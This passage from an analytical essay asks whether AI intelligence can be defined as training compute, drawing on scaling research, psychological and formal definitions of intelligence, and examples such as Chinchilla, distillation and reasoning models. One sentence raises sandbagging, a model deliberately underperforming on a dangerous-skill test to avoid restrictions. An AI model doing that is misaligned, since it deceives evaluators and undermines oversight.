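At least one company has gone past that point. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a 2026 announcement from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pre-trained model behind its earlier Composer 1. Post-training took more compute than pre-training had, so pre-training's share was below 50 percent. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the compute went into Cursor's own training, which leaves 15 percent for the base model Cursor started from.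 These are specialized coding models, and the balance may be different in general-purpose models. But it is no longer safe to assume that pre-training accounts for 99.9 percent of any new model's compute.

Anyone who defines intelligence as compute now has to decide which compute to count. If only pre-training counts, Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 are equally intelligent, because they share a pre-trained model, although Composer 1.5 did better on Cursor's internal coding benchmark. If all training counts, more than half of Composer 1.5's intelligence came from post-training, which Barak called the cherry on the cake. This also weakens his hopeful conclusion about alignment, because post-training (the "driver") now takes at least as much compute as pre-training (the "forklift").

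Reinforcement learning could use a large share of the compute and still contribute only a small share of a model's ability. According to *How well does RL scale*, reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and most of its benefit comes from letting models make productive use of longer chains of thought. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, partly disagrees. It describes the scaling data as thin and maintains that reinforcement learning also enables models to do tasks they could not do before with any amount of thinking time.

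Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model OpenAI trained to reason. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, according to the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and scored 137. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as a further tenfold increase in pre-training, yet it scored lower than o3, which had received much more reinforcement learning. Nobody can divide these scores into the shares of intelligence that each kind of training contributed, because reinforcement learning works on what pre-training has built.

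### A list of proxies and a logarithm

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the more modest suggestion of replacing opinions about intelligence and coherence with measurable proxies. He had surveyed such opinions informally, in a forerunner of the 2026 work by Hägele and colleagues. His proxies for intelligence were training compute or parameter count for machine learning models, IQ for humans, and encephalization quotient for other animals (brain size relative to the size expected for the animal's body).

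He rightly called all of these proxies, but they are of very different kinds. IQ is based on test performance, the encephalization quotient on anatomy, and training compute on what developers did. A trend in one therefore can't confirm a trend in another without further argument. Even his two measures for machines can give different results. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, so it is far more intelligent by parameter count, but the two are about equal by compute.

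The most widely read version of the idea is probably that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed these resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, so shortening the claim to "the log of compute" leaves out data. He didn't say how to add the resources up. Training compute already depends on the amount of data, and inference compute can change every time someone uses the model, so his formula doesn't assign a model one fixed intelligence.

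Altman's observation that a model's intelligence "roughly equals" the log of the resources used to train and run it is best read as a causal claim, that each tenfold increase in resources produces about the same improvement. It can't be a definition, because a definition holds exactly. "Roughly equals" implies a comparison with some other measure of intelligence, which Altman does not name. A few lines earlier, he describes artificial general intelligence in terms of ability, as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He supports the causal claim with scaling laws, but those predict loss, and separate evidence is needed to show how loss relates to ability.

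The logarithm matters for another of his observations, that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows super-exponentially. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, an exponential function of intelligence is a fixed power of resources. Value that grows faster than every exponential function of intelligence must therefore grow faster than every fixed power of resources. Past some point, each doubling of resources would multiply value by more than two, then by more than four, and so on. This is an extraordinary claim about the economy, but it sounds more modest in the original because it is stated in terms of intelligence rather than resources.

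### What the definition has in its favor

Despite these difficulties, compute has a standard unit and a true zero, which are useful properties for a measure of machine intelligence. Capability has neither, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it doesn't even have a scale with equal steps, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, he says, people cannot determine whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off. Researchers who use compute avoid this problem, but they give up the true zero if they follow Altman and take the logarithm, because the zero of a logarithm depends on the unit. A run of 10^24 FLOP scores 24 when counted in FLOP and 9 when counted in units of 10^15 FLOP.

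Compute is also known before anyone tests the model, and usually before training starts. Researchers can plan a series of models whose compute rises tenfold at each step and write down their predictions before testing the models. With a benchmark, they have to train the models first and accept however the scores are spaced.

Cheating can distort test scores but barely affects training compute. Benchmark questions often leak into training text, and a model that has seen the answers may score far above its real ability, though the leaked pages add almost nothing to the FLOP count. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance if it has learned that a high score on a dangerous skill would lead to restrictions. This would lower its score without changing its training compute.

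These protections work against the model and against accidents, but much less well against developers. A company could make its model count as more "intelligent" by training it repeatedly on the same text, or avoid attention by keeping its compute figures secret.

### Intelligence per unit of compute

The definition's biggest drawback is that it leaves no way to say that one training method makes better use of compute than another. Developers constantly look for ways to get more intelligence out of the same compute. If intelligence is compute, the ratio of intelligence to compute is 1 for every model ever trained. If intelligence is the logarithm of compute, the ratio varies with the size of the run, but any two runs of the same size still have the same ratio.

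*InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report that the developer InfiX AI published in November, shows what such a ratio needs. The company trained a language model that starts small and grows during pre-training, and it wanted a number for how efficiently this works. It calls the number "intelligence per compute". The derivation starts from an assumption about how expensive improvement is:

dC/dS = C / (α(1 − S))

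Here C is the compute already spent on pre-training, and S is the model's average benchmark score, from 0 for nothing right to 1 for everything. The left side is the extra compute needed for a small gain in score. It rises with the compute already spent and as the remaining error, 1 − S, shrinks. The constant α controls how steep the rise is, and a smaller α means that gains are more expensive. Integrating gives

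C = K(1 − S)^(−1/α)

K stands for the training recipe. A recipe with half the K reaches any given score with half the compute. InfiX AI therefore defines intelligence per compute, η, as the inverse of K:

η = 1/K = (1 − S)^(−1/α) / C

If α were 0.1, raising a score from 80 to 81 percent would take about two-thirds more compute, and raising it from 90 to 91 would take nearly three times the compute needed to reach 90. To find the real α, InfiX AI fitted a line through open models made by others. Models exactly on this line have the same η whatever their size, so η measures how far a recipe beats the trend. The company's own base model had an η about eight times that of the second-best model. Its average score was 80.59 percent, close to the 80.90 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that uses over three times as many parameters per token.

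The factor of eight is less reliable than it looks, because η depends heavily on α when two models' scores differ. If the scores are the same, α drops out and η compares only the models' compute. For example, if two models use equal compute and score 80 and 82 percent, the better one has 2.9 times the η when α is 0.1 and 8.2 times when α is 0.05. The seven rival models in the report's benchmark comparison all scored between 76.17 and 80.90 percent. If the fit used those models, that is a narrow range for estimating a slope.

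Whatever its exact value, η exists only because "intelligence" in the numerator means benchmark performance. If it meant compute, the ratio would always be 1. Effective compute does not rescue the definition if its factor for better methods is η, because multiplying C by that factor gives (1 − S)^(−1/α), which is the benchmark score on a different scale and does not contain compute.

Under the definition, much of the recent progress in AI would not count as a gain in intelligence. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member of the AI evaluator METR who prefers perplexity to raw compute as a measure for pacing AI development, because a large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from gains in compute efficiency. *InfiX-V1* reports one set of experiments in which models that gained layers partway through training reached the same loss as models trained at full size from the start, with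 about 20 percent less compute. Most people would call that an improvement in method, but under the definition the models that gained layers are about 20 percent less intelligent, even though they predict text equally well.

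## What people mean by intelligence, and where compute conflicts with it

It sounds wrong to call a model less intelligent because its developers trained it efficiently, but anyone who objects is using one of the many other meanings of the word. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts a 1986 survey in which two psychologists asked two dozen experts for a definition and got two dozen different ones. The definitions overlap a good deal, and for each of the main ones we can ask whether a model trained with more compute has to be more intelligent.

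### What ordinary people and experts list

Psychologists call people's everyday beliefs about intelligence implicit theories, as opposed to the explicit theories that researchers construct. In 1981 the psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues found three main ingredients in Americans' implicit theories: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. The list varies between cultures. *On Human Intelligence*, an overview of such research, reports rote memory as one of three factors in a study of Chinese conceptions.

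A bigger pre-training run should help with verbal ability and rote memory. It helps less with social competence, at least directly, because developers shape a model's manner mostly in post-training.

Experts have put more weight on learning and adapting, both at a symposium in 1921 and again in 1986, by which time they had added the ability to understand and control oneself (Sternberg and Kaufman, *Human Abilities*). The best-known expert definition comes from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, reprinted in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997). They called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

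The statement includes learning quickly in intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence as compute. A large FLOP count partly reflects how much text the model had to process, and needing a lot of text is the opposite of learning quickly. Gignac and Szodorai criticize the statement itself because it lists examples of intelligence without saying what makes them examples.

The everyday standard for intelligence also changes. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people revise what counts as "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing standard. Chess was a favorite test of thinking until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A FLOP count has the advantage of not shifting in this way, but it would do little to settle the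 questions people actually ask. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, whereas a definition based on training compute would have needed only a threshold and an audit.

### The general factor

People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles, memory tests and arithmetic. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general ability, which he called the g-factor, for general intelligence. Psychologists estimate it by factor analysis, a statistical method that gives each person a single score reflecting what the tests have in common. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that some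 researchers define intelligence as g.

Unlike a FLOP count, g makes sense only for a group. The psychologist Arthur Jensen stressed that it consists of differences between people. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory by testing only himself, but he could not have found g that way. IQ scores likewise show where a person stands in a population. If every developer used ten times as much compute and all models improved equally, each model's IQ-style score would stay the same, while its FLOP count would be ten times higher.

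Some explanations of g sound like explanations in terms of compute, but they describe properties of the brain. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and Jensen considered the number of neurons and how fast they conduct signals. The closest equivalents in a language model are its parameter count and running speed, not the total computation used to train it.

Raymond Cattell's refinement of the theory fits training better. He separated fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. A teenager may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but much less crystallized intelligence. More pre-training text gives a model more crystallized intelligence almost by definition. Whether it also gives the model more fluid intelligence is an empirical question, which is hard even to ask if "intelligence" means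 compute.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would cover machines as well as people. They collected existing definitions and condensed them into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Reasoning, planning and the other items on the experts' list are then means to that end, and a machine might have means that humans lack. Their formula is

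Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as a maze or a card game, sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, with a maximum of 1. The sum runs over every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

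The weights are meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that gives 58 as the next number fits the first four just as well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

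Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment, but some cases are clear enough. Deep Blue would have a very low Υ, since chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. So would a network trained only on chess, even with 10^26 FLOP.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left compute out of their formula. They consider a limit on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, we should not call it less intelligent. They accept that a machine might do well by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table, and say they do not care as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems. They treat efficiency,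 meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate goal. Like InfiX AI's ratio, that goal would be meaningless if intelligence and computation were the same thing.

### Skill from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. With unlimited training data, he argues, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like. What he wants to measure is how efficiently a system acquires skill. Apart from an average over the different courses of training the system might go through, his formula comes to this:

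intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × G / (P + E)]

The value of a task is a weight the researcher chooses. G is the difficulty of generalizing, which is zero if the simplest behavior that works in training also works in the test. P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system had at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information it received in training, measured on the same scale as P.

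Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a G of 0.5, and both start with a P of 0.1. The first needs an E of 0.4 to get there and the second needs 0.9. G/(P + E) is then 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first system and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, so by this measure the second is half as intelligent because it needed more training. A researcher who ranked them by training compute would probably put the second system first.

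But Chollet's formula counts experience and leaves out compute. He mentions that others might add computational efficiency for particular purposes, along with efficiency in time, energy and risk. Experience is also different from the number of training steps. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after 10 steps and a slow learner needs all 100, the last 90 steps count as experience only for the slow learner. A developer could use many more FLOP to train a fast learner on the same material for another month without changing its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

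Compute and Chollet's measure can also agree. In the rule C = 6ND, only D, the number of tokens, has much to do with experience, and a developer can also raise compute by increasing N, the number of parameters. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.00 for the earlier hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. It predicts the same loss for a model with 100 billion parameters and only about 380 billion tokens. The larger model would use nearly twice the compute but less than a fifth of the text. If we let loss stand in for skill and tokens for experience, and treat the two models' priors as equal, the larger model is also more intelligent by Chollet's measure. So the conflict is worst when developers use extra compute to train on more text and the model gains no skill from it.

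In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the training procedure. The finished network it generates is a "skill program", a product of intelligence that is not itself intelligent. One could instead treat the finished model as the learner, since a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Everything relevant it learned in pre-training would then count toward P, and more of it would lower the score unless skill rose enough to compensate.

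Gignac and Szodorai think Chollet's definition is too narrow, because learning is only one part of human intelligence. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve new goals using algorithms. The goals must be new because familiar tasks show achievement, which is what someone has learned in a field, or expertise, which comes from very long practice. For example, the typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students in a well-known experiment reached 68 and 82 after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them later reached 106. Nobody would conclude that they had become ten times as intelligent. In a later study, training on digits did not even improve people's memory for letters.

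Training compute resembles hours of practice. A model that practices on nearly everything people have written has practiced more broadly than those students, and may gain general abilities from it. But the more it reads, the higher its FLOP count and the fewer tests are new to it, so its scores become harder to interpret. Gignac and Szodorai judged in 2024 that there was better evidence for achievement and expertise in AI systems of the time than for intelligence. But a machine can certainly meet their requirement, for instance by solving a mathematics problem that no human has solved, since no training text contains the answer.

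### Two identical models

Suppose two language models have identical parameters, so that with the same prompt and settings they give the same answer to every question. The first took 10^24 FLOP to train. The second took 10^25, because its developers ran every calculation ten times to guard against hardware faults and kept one of the results. If intelligence is training compute, the second model is ten times as intelligent as the first, even though their answers are the same. On Altman's logarithmic version, it is one step ahead, where each step is a tenfold increase in compute.

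By nearly every other definition, they are equally intelligent. They would get the same test scores, and they have the same Υ because they choose their actions by the same rule. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that we should judge a system strictly by its responses to inputs, which gives no way to distinguish them even in principle. Chollet's formula doesn't separate them either, because repeating a calculation adds no experience.

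A defender of the compute definition might reply that the nine spare calculations shouldn't count. The usual shortcut, 6ND, would miss them, because both runs have the same N and D. But waste is harder to subtract when every step contributes something to the result. When a program fits a straight line to data points by gradual adjustment, there is normally one best line, and a program that makes smaller adjustments will reach the same line after many more of them. To say which adjustments were unnecessary, we have to look at how good the line was along the way. That means measuring performance, which the compute definition was supposed to avoid. Two separate training runs of a large network will practically never end in identical parameters, but the thought experiment doesn't require them to.

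A better reply is that some properties depend on history. A perfect copy of an antique chair is not an antique. Perhaps intelligence is similar, and two identical models can differ in intelligence because of how they were made. We sometimes judge people this way. If two students get the same mark, but one studied for a week and the other for a year, many of us would think the first is brighter. But the compute definition does the opposite, because it rates the model that needed more training compute as more intelligent.

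None of this touches the use of compute as a proxy, since developers have every reason not to waste 90 percent of their budget.

### One scale or many

All the measures so far yield a single number, but intelligence may not be a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They say AI systems have "strange intelligence", meaning that a system can be far better than any human at one thing and far worse at another, and can produce both brilliant work and bizarre mistakes in the same field.

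Chilson and Schwitzgebel take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There is no neutral way to list these kinds or to decide how much weight each should get. Their main argument is that for any reasonable set of weights, somebody can propose another that is about as reasonable and gives a very different result. Suppose one model scores 90 on mathematics and 40 on interpreting photographs, while another scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, the first model leads by 65 to 62.5. If photographs count three times as much as mathematics, the second leads by 63.75 to 52.5.

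Legg and Hutter weight environments by their simplicity, but how simple an environment is depends somewhat on the computer for which one writes the description. They admit that choosing a different computer can change which of two agents scores higher. Chollet leaves the weights to the researcher and recommends using human concerns as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that anthropocentric, and Chollet agrees that it is but thinks it necessary.

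The choice of weights matters less the more closely abilities go together. If one model is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it scores higher under any set of positive weights, and we can call it more intelligent without a scale. A larger model may come close to this when compared with a smaller one from the same family. If abilities correlate strongly, as they do in people, most reasonable weightings will also give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the human pattern carries over to machines, so they would not infer much from an AI system's IQ score. They would not infer much from a single silly mistake either. Humans fall for optical illusions, and that doesn't show that they lack general intelligence.

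Measuring compute doesn't require weighting different abilities, because a FLOP count doesn't combine them. But this doesn't answer the objection. If there is no fact about which of two models with uneven abilities is more intelligent, ranking them by FLOP can't reveal one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people who predict exponential growth in intelligence need something to put on the vertical axis. Training compute could go on that axis, provided readers understand that the graph shows compute rather than intelligence.

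### Redefining an ordinary word

Scientists often give ordinary words new meanings. In physics, the work done on an object is the force on it multiplied by the distance it moves in the direction of that force, so a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. AI researchers may ask why they can't likewise use "intelligence" to mean training compute.

Researchers can redefine intelligence, but some redefinitions are better than others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, simple and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. "Fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists gave up some similarity to that usage for a concept that was more useful to their science. Compute does well on exactness and simplicity, and scaling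 laws are evidence that it is fruitful.

Training compute has trouble meeting Carnap's requirement that a new concept be similar to the old one. He allowed considerable differences, but wanted the new concept to be usable in most of the cases where people had used the old one. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, the category otherwise stayed much the same. Training compute has no agreed value for a person or an octopus, and it can rank identical models differently. It is still a far better candidate than the time someone takes to run 100 meters, Chen's example of a hopeless definition, because compute helps to produce the abilities people mean by intelligence.

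Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing in "this AI is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he is". That may be too much to ask. Chen concedes that computer scientists use "complexity" both for the time or memory an algorithm needs and for the number of layers in a neural network, and that both uses have been useful in their fields. Carnap found that people who argued about "probability" often meant different things by it. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He called these probability1 and probability2.

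A redefinition is harmless if readers do not carry the implications of the old meaning over to the new one. In physics, a mover holding a piano in place does no work, but nobody treats that as a reason to cut his wages. A research team can also meet this condition by training a series of models, saying at the start that "intelligence" will mean compute, and comparing only those models with one another.

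Defining intelligence as training compute is much more likely to mislead in a paper's title or a news report, where few readers will have seen the definition and most care about what the word usually implies, such as whether a machine can solve problems that nobody prepared it for. A simple check is to replace "intelligence" with "training compute" in the sentence. Suppose a study finds that models trained with more compute make less consistent mistakes, and reports this as a finding about more intelligent models. A reader could conclude that any better reasoner will be erratic, however its developers trained it, but the experiment didn't show that.

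## Where training compute and ability come apart

Confusing training compute with intelligence matters because the model with more compute is often not the more capable one. Developers have found several ways to improve a model without adding to its FLOP count. A few other changes increase the count but don't improve the model.

### The same budget, divided differently

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are the classic example. For Chinchilla, the company kept about the same compute budget as for Gopher but made the model a quarter of the size and trained it on nearly five times as much text. By the 6ND rule:

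Gopher: C = 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, since the rule undercounts Gopher's. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Newer models score far higher, but the comparison is still clean because a single company trained Gopher and Chinchilla in nearly the same way.

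In the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, Gopher's limited size adds only 0.05 to its predicted loss, while its limited training text adds 0.25. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.08 and 0.16, so its smaller size raised the predicted loss by less than its additional text lowered it. By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Gopher.

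DeepMind hadn't been careless, since Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers in 2020 to put most of any extra compute into parameters. At small scale, following this advice wastes almost no compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the waste becomes significant only beyond the range Kaplan's team had tested. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023, better allocation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

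Extra compute can make a model worse if the developer runs out of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens of web text. Each pass used as much compute as the first, but after too many passes the loss on new text rose because the models were fitting the peculiarities of the training text. A larger model also did worse than a smaller one. With the number of passes tuned for each, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 600 million.

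Kim and colleagues fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorizing. They used about 30 times the usual value for their largest models, and the loss then fell steadily with size. So whether more compute made a better model on the same text depended on this setting. Such cases may become more common, since by the researchers' figures pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text by about 3 percent.

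### Better data and better methods

GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* infers from cases like this that the compute needed for a given score has been falling by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

Other estimates of that factor vary widely. A well-known one is 3 a year, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the figure in its title by subjectively weighting the rates at different levels of capability, while the median rate is about 16. Epoch AI's post settles on roughly 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though its writer acknowledges that the guess is somewhat arbitrary.

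One reason the estimates vary is the method. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and measures how fast that amount falls. With few models, the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at a factor of about 3 a year, but for the cost of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

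Experiments give smaller numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Changing both was equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute over the six years, or about 1.57 times per year, which is less than the 44-fold increase that multiplying the two separate gains would give. Text collections had improved partly because their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages that help a model most. Patel and Han warn that such careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to take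 in a lot of mediocre text.

Data and training recipe also affect scores in larger runs. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes two pilot runs and a main run for a model with 30 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens in each run, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The team changed the data and the recipe together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

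#### Gains that depend on scale

An earlier study estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated where that gain came from. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, about a third of the product of their separate gains.

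Comparing LSTMs and Transformers at different scales explained much of the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from the switch to Transformers alone, and a 3,360-fold reduction from all the improvements that could be accounted for.

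The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's post describes their extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude as heroic. The exact factors may well be wrong, but the measured gap did widen with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method could hurt at small scale and help at large scale. In that case, a recipe that was better than another at 10^18 FLOP would be worse at 10^23, and knowing which recipe each model used wouldn't be enough to correct a ranking by compute.

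### More post-training

OpenAI's training compute grew about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The compute figures are estimates, but Epoch AI was fairly confident about which model used more.

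In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level expected from ten times GPT-4's compute. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

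The change came from reasoning training, the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training, instead of $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on ordinary post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competition left too little time for the experiments that would have required.

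This comparison covers only the final training run. If we include the experiments that led up to it, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, so which model used more depends on whether we count those experiments.

The effect of post-training is easier to separate from that of pre-training in Anthropic's figures. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, so better pre-training can't explain much of the rise. Ivanov estimates that, among 19 open reasoning models, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity. This accounts for part of the faster rise in such indices since reasoning models appeared.

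All of these causes affect a comparison between xAI's Grok-3 and the Claude models released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Grok-3, from early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and 机器之心's report of Sam McCandlish's statement says these include models that advanced the frontier of capability. Defining intelligence as training compute would make Grok-3 more than four times as intelligent as these models.

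### More time to think

A model's performance can also change after its release, when its training compute is fixed. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10 billion parameters uses 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and 10^15 for one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The training compute is the same in both cases, but on a hard problem the second answer is much more likely to be right.

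In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 with two different amounts of computation for reasoning. The model solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles with the smaller amount and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much. Scores on hard mathematics problems similarly rise by roughly equal steps each time the number of reasoning tokens is multiplied by a fixed factor. Improving performance through longer reasoning therefore takes large increases in computation, but in a comparison of two models it can easily outweigh a difference in training.

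A researcher can control for how much models reason by giving each the same budget, set in either tokens or FLOP. A large model uses more FLOP per token than a small one, so an equal FLOP budget lets the small model write more. The choice of unit can therefore change which model scores higher, and knowing how much compute went into training each model doesn't help the researcher choose.

### Learning from a larger model

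In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student can learn from all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token that actually came next. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute and 40 percent fewer parameters.

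That 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. Including it brings DistilBERT's total to 103 percent of BERT's. Compute doesn't track capability under either count. Under the first, DistilBERT is nearly as capable as BERT with less than a thirtieth of the compute, and under the second, it is slightly less capable with slightly more compute.

A student model can be the same size as each of its teachers. Kim and colleagues trained eight models of 300 million parameters each on the same text and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss. They then distilled the group into a single model of the same size, which kept 83 percent of the improvement. Its loss was lower than they predict for an infinitely large model trained on the same text without teachers.

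There is a good case for counting the teacher's compute when regulators want to know what resources a model took, and it also matters for forecasts. Epoch AI's post observes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't open up new ones. But a teacher may have a hundred students, and adding its full compute to each student's total counts the same computation a hundred times. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students makes each one's total fall whenever the teacher is used to train another, which is absurd for a measure of a student's intelligence.

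It is also unclear how much of other models' training compute to include in a model's total. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and much of the web now contains text that models wrote. Outsiders often don't know that a model learned from another model's outputs. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, o3's scores are partly due to a very large training run that isn't included in its own FLOP count.

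### Thousands of models at once

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well training compute predicts ability across the field as a whole. They used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and about 2,400 that they evaluated themselves, all with openly available parameters. The six benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, several kinds of reasoning and instruction following.

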